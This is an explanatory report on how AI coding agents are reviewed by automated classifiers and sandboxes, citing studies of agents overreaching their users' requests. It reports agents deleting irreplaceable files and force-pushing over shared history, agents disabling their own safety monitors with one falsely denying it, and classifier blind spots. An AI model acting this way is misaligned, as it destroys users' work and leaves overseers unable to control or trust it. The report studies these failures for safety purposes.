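The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the action before deciding again. In both stages the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of earlier actions, which might contain an attacker's instructions. But a command's text may not reveal its effects, and the classifier stopped few of the hidden side effects in CAPER's tests.

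When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the process if there is nobody to ask.

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors in March 2026, using real actions from its employees' sessions and synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
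|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cut false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also let through more harmful actions. The 17% miss rate is about 9 of the 52 overeager actions, and with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic's later study with 1,053 testers found a lower miss rate of 11%, but it used clearly dangerous commands, so the lower rate doesn't show that the classifier improved.

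### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the shared history of the code. The user asked for a clean-up but never agreed to lose that history. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its drawbacks.

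This error matters a great deal for side effects. "Free 200 gigabytes" is also a real request related to deletion, but it doesn't mention the colleague's cache. A reviewer could see that deleting the cache is irreversible and still allow it because the user asked for space.

Under the audit rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, "go ahead" covers only what the agent has just proposed. An enthusiastic question doesn't count as permission, and neither does silence, approval of other work, or the agent's belief that the user clearly wanted the change. Asking after the action doesn't excuse it. Anthropic's classifier already has similar instructions, such as treating "can we fix this?" as a question, so the difficulty seems to lie in applying such rules rather than writing them.

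By August 2026, Anthropic was giving the classifier the project's current state before commands that could discard unsaved work, and having it check whether code was about to go to a public destination. Changes like these helped reduce its miss rate on one set of synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. They should help it recognise danger, but in most of the March misses it had already recognised the danger.

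Auto mode's errors now affect many more people because, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can edit the project's files but by default can't use the network or change files elsewhere. To go beyond these limits, it has to request approval. When auto-review is on, a second agent, rather than the user, answers the request.

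*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Codex therefore interrupted the user 3 times instead of 720.

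It is harder to tell whether the reviewer approved the right actions. It approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, but users often approve requests without reading them carefully. It refused 90.3% of synthetic examples of overeager behaviour. Claude Code's classifier caught 83%, but Anthropic's examples came from real sessions, so the figures can't show which product is safer.

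The reviewer also does not check the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary. Of the 207 reports of damage that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 58% involved no harm outside the project, so a reviewer at the project's boundary might not have checked many of the actions behind those reports.

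| | Magentic-UI | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Actions labelled "never irreversible" | Reading, edits inside the project, and commands that narrow user rules allow | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewing model decides | Whether to ask the user | Whether to block the action | Whether to block the action |
| What follows a refusal | The user has said no | The agent finds a safer way or asks the user | The agent finds a safer way or asks the user |
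| When repeated refusals stop the agent | – | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

In Codex, a user can overrule a refusal, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action, so it doesn't carry over to similar actions later. The reviewer can still refuse the retry.

On the server, the colleague's cache is outside the user's project, so both coding agents would normally send the deletion to a reviewer. If the reviewer blocked it, the agent could compress the archive or ask the user. It would be up to the user to ask the colleague.

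### Does automated review reduce harm in real use?

The most direct evidence is Anthropic's earlier-mentioned comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 is about as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, with serious harm in 63 of each. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common. Something like this could happen if the system flags more auto mode sessions because the agent does more in each one. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck,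 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

People also seem to choose manual approval for riskier work. Vorwerck interviewed Anthropic customers, including an engineer who turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and another who does so when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

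### What agents do when nothing stops them

Independent researchers have tested agents with the usual confirmations turned off, which shows more about the agents' own judgement. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four products on 500 ordinary tasks in which an agent could do more than the user had asked. In one, the user asked for a quick tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two were rubbish, but another was the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and three of the four products deleted it.

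The researchers ran three models in all four products and counted a run as overeager if the agent did anything outside the permitted scope.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

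The software around the model greatly affected how often it overreached. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing. Despite this caution, OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the others, although the researchers excluded its runs that timed out. The rates may be too high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those that the automatic rules had counted as overreaching were acceptable. These all came from one type of scenario.

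Agents respected limits much better when the prompt spelled them out. In a separate set of 76 tasks in Claude Code, removing a passage about what the agent was allowed to do raised the rate of overreach from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. The effect was much smaller when the researchers also varied other features of the tasks (2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6). Still, people seldom list everything an agent should leave alone, so a test whose prompts do will probably make agents look safer than they are. *SNARE* (2026), which generated tasks designed to provoke overreach, found overreach in 19.5% of 10,000 runs.

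In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how coding agents handle incomplete instructions. They wrote 2,208 versions of 69 software tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Some versions named the exact target, while others used a vague phrase like "the old one". The researchers tested five combinations of a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini or DeepSeek-v4) and a coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode).

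The agents changed the wrong thing or did too much in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the combination of model and harness, and in 56% to 68% of the runs where they acted at all. They asked a question in anywhere from 1.7% of runs (DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode) to 44.5% (Haiku in Claude Code).

Much of this evidence concerns ambiguous instructions, but some concerns side effects. When the instruction named the exact target, agents that acted still exceeded the permitted scope 31% of the time. Agents also acted almost as often when a mistake would spread through a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). An agent that followed the expected-cost rule would ask much more readily when a mistake would spread. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when the target is missing, whereas a larger possible loss signals danger without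 pointing to any missing fact.

Newer models also overreach. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) is a benchmark of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. According to a summary in *DelegationBench* (2026), agents overreached in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, depending on the model and setup. Ordinary pressure in the task led to more overreach than attackers' hidden instructions did. Agents consulted the user in 31.8% of runs overall. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. The odds of overreach were 40% lower in runs where the agent asked. This is a correlation, so asking may partly be a sign of a more careful run.

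Agents sometimes fail to act on what they know. *DelegationBench* reports that models ask for permission less often while working than their own judgements about the same kind of decision would suggest. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) analysed 19,371 runs in which coding agents could run into an obstacle. The agents usually found evidence that they were blocked, but they often kept going anyway, sometimes using unsafe workarounds. Better detection of obstacles would therefore not be enough to make agents like these stop.

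### What developers complain about

Everyday use looks less alarming. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes and gone beyond the request in 10%, for example by changing code when the developer had only asked a question about it.

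In about 90% of the episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Another 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly because the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. But the study could detect only problems that developers noticed and complained about in the chat, so it would miss a deleted file nobody had looked for yet.

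Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message they sent. A smaller share of their objections concerned unrequested changes, while a larger share concerned instructions the agent had broken. This suggests agents improved faster at staying within a request than at following explicit rules.

### When a routine instruction seems to permit too much

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring during two internal coding jobs. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts. Another removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it hadn't. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System*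 (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider these incidents among its most severe.

The most innocent explanation is that the agents made the same mistake as Claude Code's classifier by taking a narrow instruction as consent to a much larger effect. An instruction not to send chat messages has no bearing on whether security alerts matter. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring.

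The remedy depends on whether the agent was overzealous or wanted to avoid monitoring. An overzealous agent might ask first if it learned that switching off a monitor needs separate permission. An agent that wanted to avoid monitoring would have a reason not to ask, so only a control outside the agent would help. The false denial makes it harder to believe that the agent was merely overzealous, at least for the second agent.

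### Does training to finish tasks discourage asking?

Developers train coding agents largely on tasks where success means producing a working change. Trębacz and colleagues think this pushes agents to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, which is partly why OpenAI gave the approval decision to a separate reviewer.

The best evidence comes from *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 200 reports of software bugs that had already been fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone, but the agents changed it in 35% to 65% of cases.

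Telling the agents to reproduce the bug before fixing it did not help. Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65.5% of cases with this instruction and 65.0% without it. Adding that it should make no changes if the bug was gone raised the figure to 80.5%. Yet the model detected that the bug was already fixed about equally often under both instructions (79.5% and 81.0% of cases). In many cases, it detected that there was nothing to fix and changed the code anyway, apparently because it didn't treat doing nothing as success. More reasoning time made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini, the model used for that test.

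Gloaguen and colleagues blame training in which most tasks require a change. This is plausible, but they didn't train any models, so they couldn't test it directly. None of these studies compared two versions of a model that differed only in how much their training rewarded finishing the task.

Some evidence suggests that training agents to complete tasks need not stop them from asking. Models from different developers ask at very different rates, although all must be good at completing tasks. The surrounding software also affects how often they ask. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex makes it easier to ask the user a question. Further training can help too. OpenAI reports that training a model to remember its instructions during long tasks kept it better aligned with what users wanted, and DosSantos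 DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model learned to escalate at the right point when it had the probabilities.

Training that rewards task completion probably makes agents less likely to ask unless developers also reward good questions. But rewarding caution alone could make agents hold back or ask too often. The instruction that stopped Sonnet 4.6 from changing working code also made it more likely to leave broken code alone. When an earlier fix was wrong or incomplete, it made no changes in 81% of cases, up from 71%. Some developers in Tang and colleagues' sessions complained that agents kept asking for confirmation after being told to stop. To train for the right balance, developers would need many examples of people saying which interruptions were worthwhile, and Magentic-UI's designers lacked such data.
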